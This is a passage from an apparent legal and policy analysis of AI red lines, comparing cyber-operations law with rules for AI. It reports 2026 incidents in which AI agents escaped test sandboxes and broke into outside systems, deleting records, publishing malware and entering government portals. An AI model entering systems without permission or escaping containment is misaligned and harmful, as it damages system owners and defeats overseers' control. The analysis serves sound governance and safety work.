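States could not accept a law of self-defence that required them to wait for an attack to cause harm before responding. Lawyers avoid this requirement in two ways, both of which extend to cyber operations.

One approach is to count intended effects, as France and Australia do. A government can then judge a failed operation, such as the blocked attack on the Polish heating plant, by the effects it was meant to have, as courts do with attempted murder.

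Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to an armed attack that "occurs", and some states read this literally, as ruling out self-defence before an attack. Most of the Tallinn Manual experts thought that a state may act earlier if an armed attack is imminent, meaning that the attacker is clearly committed to it and the victim would otherwise lose its last good chance to defend itself. They treated a logic bomb, which goes off by itself when certain conditions arise, as an imminent attack if those conditions are likely to occur, much like a mine in a shipping lane. They considered malware that waits for a remote command to be only a capability until the attacker decides to use it.

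Intended effects and imminence both depend on someone's plan to cause harm. In a cyber operation, an intelligence service can look for orders, preparations and threats, and a court can later infer intent from the malware's design. When an AI agent does harm that nobody wanted, there is no such plan to find, because the developer and customer wanted only to sell a useful product and save time, respectively.

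An AI system with an undiscovered fault is somewhat like a logic bomb, since it needs no further human decision to do damage. But whoever plants a logic bomb knows what will set it off. The AI system's developer and potential victim may both be unaware of what would trigger the fault, so they can't judge whether those conditions are likely to occur.

Drafters could still keep half of the doctrine, because the idea of a last good chance to act makes sense without an attacker. For a model that a developer runs on its own servers, the chance lasts as long as the developer can withdraw the model. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the chance ends when they are published. If a model might copy itself or resist being switched off, the last good chance may come during training, before employees have started using it. An AI rule could require a check before each of these moments. The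 rule would then need some observable reason to suspect a particular model, in place of evidence about a particular enemy, and technical features could provide that reason.

### How far existing law carries over

Some lawyers think governments already have much of the law they need. One argument, published in Just Security, is that most international rules are general enough to cover new technology and that lawyers should interpret them in light of new social facts. This approach works best when a state uses AI to do something that is already unlawful.

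Harold Koh's 2012 speech committed the United States to an effects test for cyber operations. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that technology executives' warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The Oxford Process, which Koh has described, might offer a method. Koh and other lawyers formed it during the COVID-19 pandemic, when official talks on cyber norms had stalled, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. They published several statements, each signed by more than 100 experts, on how existing law protects hospitals, elections and infrastructure from cyber operations, and they plan to address AI.

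Statements like these are quick to produce and can explain what the law already forbids. They can't require a company to submit a model to inspectors, because no general rule of international law does. They also need governments to adopt them. As of October 2026, only 37 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

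UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) considers how the UN's voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace might translate to military AI, and draws lessons about convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence building. These lessons would be useful whether states based a red line on consequences or on technical features. The difficulty with intention arises again, because one norm asks states not to conduct cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure", and that wording would not cover an accident caused by an autonomous agent. UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* finds that the governance of AI in cyber security does not clearly fit the existing UN framework, which combines norms and international law with work on threats, confidence building and capacity building.

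The Article 36 review may be the most useful thing to carry over, because it applies an effects test before anyone is hurt. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* suggests that experience with cyber weapons, which also change after their first approval, can help states decide when an AI tool that keeps learning needs a review. The review is a limited model for AI rules, however, because a state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and knows roughly what it wants each one to do. A developer of a general-purpose AI system knows much less about how it will be used.

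### A mixed design

A rule can use consequences to define what it forbids and measurable features or capabilities to decide whose models need a check beforehand. Gupta and Reddie propose a version of this. They would keep computation thresholds as secondary tools that officials update when tests show that a dangerous ability needs less hardware than before.

1. Governments list the harms they want to prevent, with amounts where they can agree on them, such as deaths or person-hours without electricity.
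2. Technical experts work out what a model would have to be able to do to cause each harm. For a grid attack, this might include finding an unknown flaw in control software and writing working code to exploit it.
3. A regulator sets cheap screening criteria, such as training computation, perplexity and scores on public benchmarks. A model that meets any one of them needs a check. Meeting a criterion is not a breach.
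4. Independent evaluators test the model for the abilities on the list before the last good chance to act, which for some models means before the company uses them internally.
5. If a listed harm is reasonably likely, the developer must add safeguards and pass another test, or stop. Going ahead without a test, or after failing one, is a breach even if no harm follows.
6. When harm or a near miss occurs anyway, investigators report what the screening and the tests missed, and the regulator changes the criteria without renegotiating the list of harms.

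The tests in the fourth step would have to measure what a model can do as well as its knowledge. Gupta and Reddie criticise an existing benchmark, WMDP, because a model can answer detailed questions about chemical precursors without being able to plan a workable synthesis.

Three made-up models show how the design differs from its rivals.

| Model | Ban above 10^26 operations | Rule about harm alone | Mixed design |
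|---|---|---|---|
| A translation model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations that cannot attack anything | Forbidden | No breach | Evaluators test it and clear it. |
| A coding model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations that can break into grid networks unaided | Allowed | A breach only after a blackout | Its coding scores trigger a test, and the developer must add safeguards or stop. |
| A tiny model that recognises targets for drones | Allowed | A breach only after unlawful deaths | The screening misses it unless developers must also declare what a model is for. |

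The drone model is a weakness. Governments could add a question about purpose to the screening criteria, but they would probably exempt their own armed forces.

The EU's AI Act already resembles the third and fourth steps, since crossing 10^25 operations brings a duty to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. However, it lacks an agreed list of harms and does not make independent testing a condition of release. Kaplan's figures weaken this kind of threshold less than they would weaken a ban, because the threshold is only one of several reasons to check a model.

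In daily practice, the mixed design would be nearly the same as a capability-based line, because most developers would deal with tests and never with a disaster. But the regulator can still use the list of harms to decide which abilities to test for and to justify dropping a criterion that has stopped predicting anything. Without the list, a benchmark score could become the aim, as Gupta and Reddie think happened with computation.

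Testing has statistical limits too. If a model passes 3,000 realistic tests without a failure, evaluators can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. At a million uses a day, that could still mean almost 1,000 failures. More tests help, but nobody can run enough of them for failures that are very rare and very damaging, so evaluators also have to examine the safeguards and the developer's ability to withdraw the model. Gupta and Reddie add that developers can train their models to do well on a benchmark, and that a central testing body can become a bottleneck that favours companies with privileged access to it.

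Verification seems more manageable than the interviewed scientist feared, at least for large developers. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on developing and deploying frontier models can be designed so that outsiders can verify and audit them. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan has suggested placing evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators could at least confirm which models exist and whether the company tested them. The two OpenAI essays do not mention outside checks.

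Drafters would also have to decide what happens when a model passes every test and then causes a forbidden harm. If passing were a complete defence, developers would aim to satisfy the evaluators and neglect dangers the tests did not cover. If passing gave no protection, they would have little reason to cooperate with the tests. A reasonable compromise would protect an honest developer from punishment but still require it to suspend the model and compensate the victims. A developer that had hidden evidence from the evaluators would lose this protection.

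## The AI intrusions of 2026 tested against four kinds of red line

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic entered computer systems without the owners' permission. Nobody at either company had picked the real targets, and the harm was small. Both companies have described what happened, so drafters can check which of the four kinds of red line the agents crossed.

### The Australian health portal

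On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Portal, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* attributes the date to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who said the agent had been researching public health spending. The agent accessed public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Albanese said much the same about personal information, but the investigation was continuing.

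Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, describe the portal as containing "private information". This is hard to reconcile with Albanese's description of it as a public statistics site with non-sensitive data, but they agree with him that the agents did not open anyone's medical records. OpenAI's agents also breached Victoria's health department and a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales.

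OpenAI learned of the Medicare intrusion in mid-August. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, by writing to a generic email address. Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, points out that OpenAI's chief executive had met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and apparently did not mention the intrusion. Albanese made the intrusion public on 23 September and called the situation "obviously unacceptable".

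OpenAI apologised within a week. It promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force (The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026)). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers to answer for the incident (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026)). Albanese has promised "legal consequences", but Hall notes that no court has yet heard a case about an agent that hacked on its own.

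### Hugging Face and the Claude incidents

In July, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the models were taking tests of hacking ability and that the intrusion was an unintended by-product of their attempts to pass. Earlier that month, agents had caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal software tools. OpenAI's running account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, still describes the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe activity of this kind by its models.

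This incident led OpenAI to review its models' activity, and it found the Australian intrusions. It also led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three more cases, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September Anthropic added a fourth, which the first search had missed. In all four, testers had told a Claude model to break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

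- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and then entered a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into accounts that had nothing to do with its task, and stopped when it recognised a real company.

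By the end of July Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations in the first batch, and neither had noticed anything.

### Which lines the agents crossed

This test uses one specific version of each line. The consequence-based line forbids harm comparable to a use of force. The conduct-based line forbids an AI system from entering a computer system without the owner's permission. The capability-based line forbids developers from running a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in protected systems without human help. The technical line forbids training a model with more than 10^26 operations.

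| Incident | Consequence | Conduct | Capability | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Australian portal | Not crossed: nobody was hurt and no service stopped. | Crossed: it opened non-public files. | Unclear: entering a statistics site does not show this ability. | Unknown: there is no public figure. |
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | Not crossed: there are no reports of injury or physical damage. | Crossed: they entered another company's systems. | Crossed: they used a flaw that nobody had known about. | Unknown: there is no public figure. |
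| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Not crossed: Anthropic does not rate it as worse than the others. | Crossed: it entered outside systems. | Unclear: Anthropic has studied this case least. | Probably not crossed: most Claude models of 2026 are below the line. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not crossed, although it deleted records. | Crossed: it entered a company's database. | Not shown: basic techniques were enough. | Probably not crossed, for the same reason. |
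| Claude Mythos 5 | Not crossed: the software was online for about an hour. | Crossed: it used a security company's credentials. | Probably crossed: an earlier Mythos model had this ability. | Possibly crossed, on an outsider's guess. |
| Internal Claude research model | Not crossed: it stopped before doing serious damage. | Crossed, although it stopped later. | Probably crossed: it is about as capable as Mythos 5. | Unknown: there is no public figure. |

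None of the six intrusions comes near the use-of-force threshold. The deletion of records comes closest, but even a lawyer who counts the destruction of data as harm would struggle to compare it with an air raid. All six cross the red line against unauthorised access.

The capability column depends partly on tests from before the incidents. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking challenges in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. It was the first model to complete a simulated network intrusion of 32 steps, though it struggled against a well-defended network. Anthropic had already decided in April not to release it generally. But a limit on release would have made little difference to the incidents in the table, because the companies were running the models internally. Opus 4.7,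 which did the most damage of the four Claude models, used weak passwords and other basic openings, so a line drawn at advanced hacking ability would have been in the wrong place.

The technical column is mostly guesswork. Even exact figures would not distinguish a model that breaks into a government website from one that gives up when the site denies it access, since both might have been trained with the same amount of computation.

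### Whether the rule should require intent

Laws against hacking usually require intent to gain access. If the conduct-based line had the same requirement, it would probably miss every incident in the table. OpenAI said of the Australian case that its models "took actions we did not intend". *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

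A rule based instead on what the model knew would be very hard to apply, judging by Anthropic's reports. In July the company said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it concluded that Claude's statements about its beliefs were not enough to support so strong a claim. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised the signs of a real system in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

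Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and found no proof that the model was knowingly dishonest. Even with the transcripts, the model and tools for looking inside it, Anthropic could not fully determine what the model believed. A regulator would do no better, so a usable ban on unauthorised access has to define the breach without reference to intention or belief, though both could still affect the penalty. Rajesh Veeraraghavan, a Georgetown University professor quoted by Hall, similarly thinks OpenAI should answer for the Australian intrusion even if the intent behind it is unclear.

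### How much the comparison proves

The table's evidence for conduct-based lines is weaker than it looks. The companies found these incidents by searching for unauthorised access, so a ban on unauthorised access was bound to fit them. The same ban would look useless if it were tested against a list of deaths to which chatbots had contributed.

The harm was also small, so a line meant for disasters may have been in the right place. If crossing it allowed governments to shut a developer down, few people would want it to count as crossed when an agent read aggregate health statistics. Much of Albanese's anger was about the late and careless notice, which is a separate issue from where the line should be.

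One reply is that the effects were small partly by luck. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious software belonged to security firms, which install new software to check it. Ordinary businesses might have installed it too. The internal research model stopped by itself, but when Anthropic replayed the transcript from the point where the model had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of the replays. Anthropic does not know whether the model would have stopped later in the others.

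A consequence-based line with the "reasonably likely" wording could, in principle, take account of this. But someone would have to show that serious harm was likely, and a few lucky escapes do not establish that. It seems fairer to say that a severe-harm line gave no useful information in 2026 than that it failed.

The conduct-based line has the opposite problem, because agents crossed it so often. Hashim reports that Google's models hacked other companies in May, so at least three leading developers would have been in breach within one year. Researchers at Transluce, an AI safety organisation, found signs that OpenAI agents had been trying to get into websites from March until mid-September. If each breach had meant a ban, most of the industry's leading models would now be illegal. Governments would not have enforced such bans, and an unenforced red line is of little use. A ban on unauthorised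 access therefore needs a mild first consequence, such as suspending the agent and telling the system's owner.

### Respect for sovereignty

The law of cyber operations has a rule with a lower threshold that resembles this ban. Rule 4 of the 2017 Tallinn Manual forbids states from conducting cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty, meaning its authority over its own territory and government. An operation can violate sovereignty by infringing the other state's territorial integrity, for example by wrecking a server there, or by interfering with or taking over functions that belong to government, such as elections or tax collection.

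Governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace and, if it is, how much an intruder must do to break it. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts them into three camps. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state is a violation. Most Western governments agree with the Tallinn experts that a violation requires physical damage, loss of function or interference with government functions. Britain still does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

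The Dutch government gives the main legal argument against the British view. In the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had breached a customary duty not to violate another state's sovereignty. The Dutch reason that if a state can breach this duty, it is an obligation and not merely a principle behind other rules. The argument is strong, but the case involved mined harbours and overflights by aircraft, so a government can accept the judgment and still doubt that the duty covers someone on another continent reading a file.

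Kurosaki traces the disagreement to governments wanting protection from intrusion while still spying on others, and argues that AI makes that protection more valuable. If a foreign agency copies the weights of a valuable model, the developer's computers lose no function. Under the US and UK positions, the theft is therefore lawful, or at least not clearly unlawful. Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the strict rule. The number of governments supporting that rule may be growing, but a custom is hard to establish while the states with the most practice have not accepted it.

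If a foreign intelligence service had run the agent that entered the Australian portal, France and the African Union would call the intrusion a violation. On the Tallinn view it probably would not be one, because nothing broke and Australians could presumably still look up Medicare statistics, though the files the agent wrote to the server make the case a little less clear. Britain would not call it a violation either, because its test is coercion and nobody had coerced Australia.

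These rules bind states, so none of them applied to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that the US government directed the agent, so Australia could not accuse the US of the intrusion. Many lawyers think a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm foreign states. But the US government would have breached that duty only if it had known about the intrusion, and OpenAI itself found out two months later.

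However, the strict rule would be easier to apply to companies than to governments, because no company has an accepted right to enter foreign networks in secret. Security-testing firms already ask the owner for permission first. An AI red line that covered only companies could therefore adopt the French and African rule without reopening the argument about espionage.

### Van Benthem's question about unintended harm

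In October 2026, Tsvetelina van Benthem used that year's incidents to raise a question about states in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect*, published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. So far the incidents have been between companies, or between a company and a government. But suppose a state uses an AI model to defend its networks, and the model mounts an operation that interferes with another country's sovereignty without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. Has the first state broken the law, even though nobody meant to harm anyone or could reliably have predicted what the model would do?

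Van Benthem sets aside the dispute over whether the obligation exists and looks for its elements in published national positions. The main question is whether those elements include intent or some other state of mind.

The two bases in Rule 4 may differ on whether intent is required. Territorial integrity seems to leave little room for such a requirement, because a server that an agent has crashed is out of action whether or not anyone intended it. Interference with a government function can also happen by accident. Taking over such a function is harder to imagine without a purpose, although van Benthem's examples include a report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website and turned it into a notice board for other agents. If it had been a ministry's website, something close to a takeover would have occurred without anyone intending it.

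The argument against requiring intent for a use of force also applies to violations of sovereignty. If intent were required, a state could send out an unpredictable agent and answer every complaint by saying that nobody had chosen the target. The main objection is that, without an intent requirement, a state would be in breach for pure accidents. This matters less for sovereignty than for force, because a violation of sovereignty alone never entitles the victim to respond with force.

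### The Australian facts, varied

The intrusion at the Medicare portal did little harm, so it tests each red line only against a low-harm case. Hypothetical changes to the facts show where the verdicts would differ.

In the first variation, the agent also deletes the portal's records, and no backup exists. In the second, it gets from the portal into the payment system, and the government cannot pay Medicare benefits for a week. In the third, three patients die because they put off treatment while they waited for their money. In the fourth, 60 patients die for the same reason. In both cases, investigators can trace the deaths to the stoppage, and someone could have foreseen them.

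| Facts | Harm at the level of force | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Unauthorised access | Sovereignty on the Tallinn view, if a state had run the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they happened | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed | Probably not violated |
| Records deleted for good | Probably not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed | Probably violated |
| Payments stopped for a week | Disputed | Not crossed | Crossed | Violated |
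| Three deaths | Crossed | Not crossed | Crossed | Violated |
| Sixty deaths | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed | Violated |

The agent crosses the sovereignty line first, when it deletes records that a government body needs for its work. When it stops payments, whether it has crossed the use-of-force line is unclear. Norway might count the stopped payments as a severe disruption of the state, while a government that looks for physical damage would not. The agent clearly crosses that line when the first people die. It crosses the numerical line last, at the 51st death.

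The payments also show how much depends on the unit. Suppose the government owes A$600 million that week to 1.5 million people, and everyone gets the money seven days late. If the only loss is interest at 5 per cent a year, it comes to

$$600{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 \times \frac{7}{365} \approx \text{A\$}575{,}000$$

which is nowhere near a billion dollars. Measured in time, the same stoppage is 10.5 million person-days without money that people were owed. A drafter who thinks a week without health payments should count as serious harm would have to choose the second unit.

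The table omits the capability-based and technical red lines because their results are the same in every row. Each row involves the same model, with the same abilities and training.

The verdict on unauthorised access does not change either, though there would have been no breach if the agent had given up when the site first refused. Some of OpenAI's other cases are borderline. Smalley and Greig report that agents tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website, so the rule would have to specify whether attempts count. Agents also copied data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission without their trainers' authorisation, but the Commission had published that data, so copying it should not breach a rule that protects owners. OpenAI made a similar judgement about a fourth Australian body, the Institute of Health and Welfare, where it thought the activity "seemed consistent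 with public access", though a developer should probably not make that judgement alone.

Suppose instead that the Australian government had deployed the agent, given it access to the payment system, and then found that it had stopped all payments for a week. The public would have suffered the same harm, but the agent would not have crossed the conduct-based line, because it had permission to be in the system. Only a rule about consequences would cover this case, which may become more common than unauthorized intrusion as governments come to rely on agents for routine work.

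### The mixed design on the same facts

Under the mixed design, which lists forbidden harms and uses tests beforehand to prevent them, whether OpenAI was in breach depends on what it had done before 18 June. If the model met one of the screening criteria and OpenAI gave it live internet access without an independent test, OpenAI was in breach in every row of the table, including the one where the agent only read statistics. If evaluators had tested the model and cleared it, OpenAI was not in breach in any row. The amount of harm affects what happens next. The real intrusion would count as a near miss, and investigators would ask what the tests had overlooked. In the row with the stopped payments and every row after it, assuming governments had listed these harms and measured them in person-days, OpenAI would have to suspend the model and compensate the victims.

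The evaluators might well have cleared the agent. Its job was to look up health statistics, and a test of whether a model can break into a network does not establish whether it will do so when a website refuses a request. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave it no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that it had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed signals about what was real and no permitted solution. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of trials and two newer models were willing in about 30 per cent.

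The tests were themselves dangerous, which is a more awkward problem. The Hugging Face intrusion and all four Claude incidents happened while companies were testing models' hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off. A design that makes such tests compulsory would produce more of them. Using independent evaluators would not fully solve the problem, because an outside firm had built the environments that failed to contain the Claude models. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In that case the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

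The mixed design therefore needs an additional rule, because without one a developer whose model had passed its tests could enter a government's files without breaking any rule. A flat ban on unauthorised access that also covered evaluators would close that gap and give everyone who runs a dangerous test a reason to check first whether the model can reach the internet.
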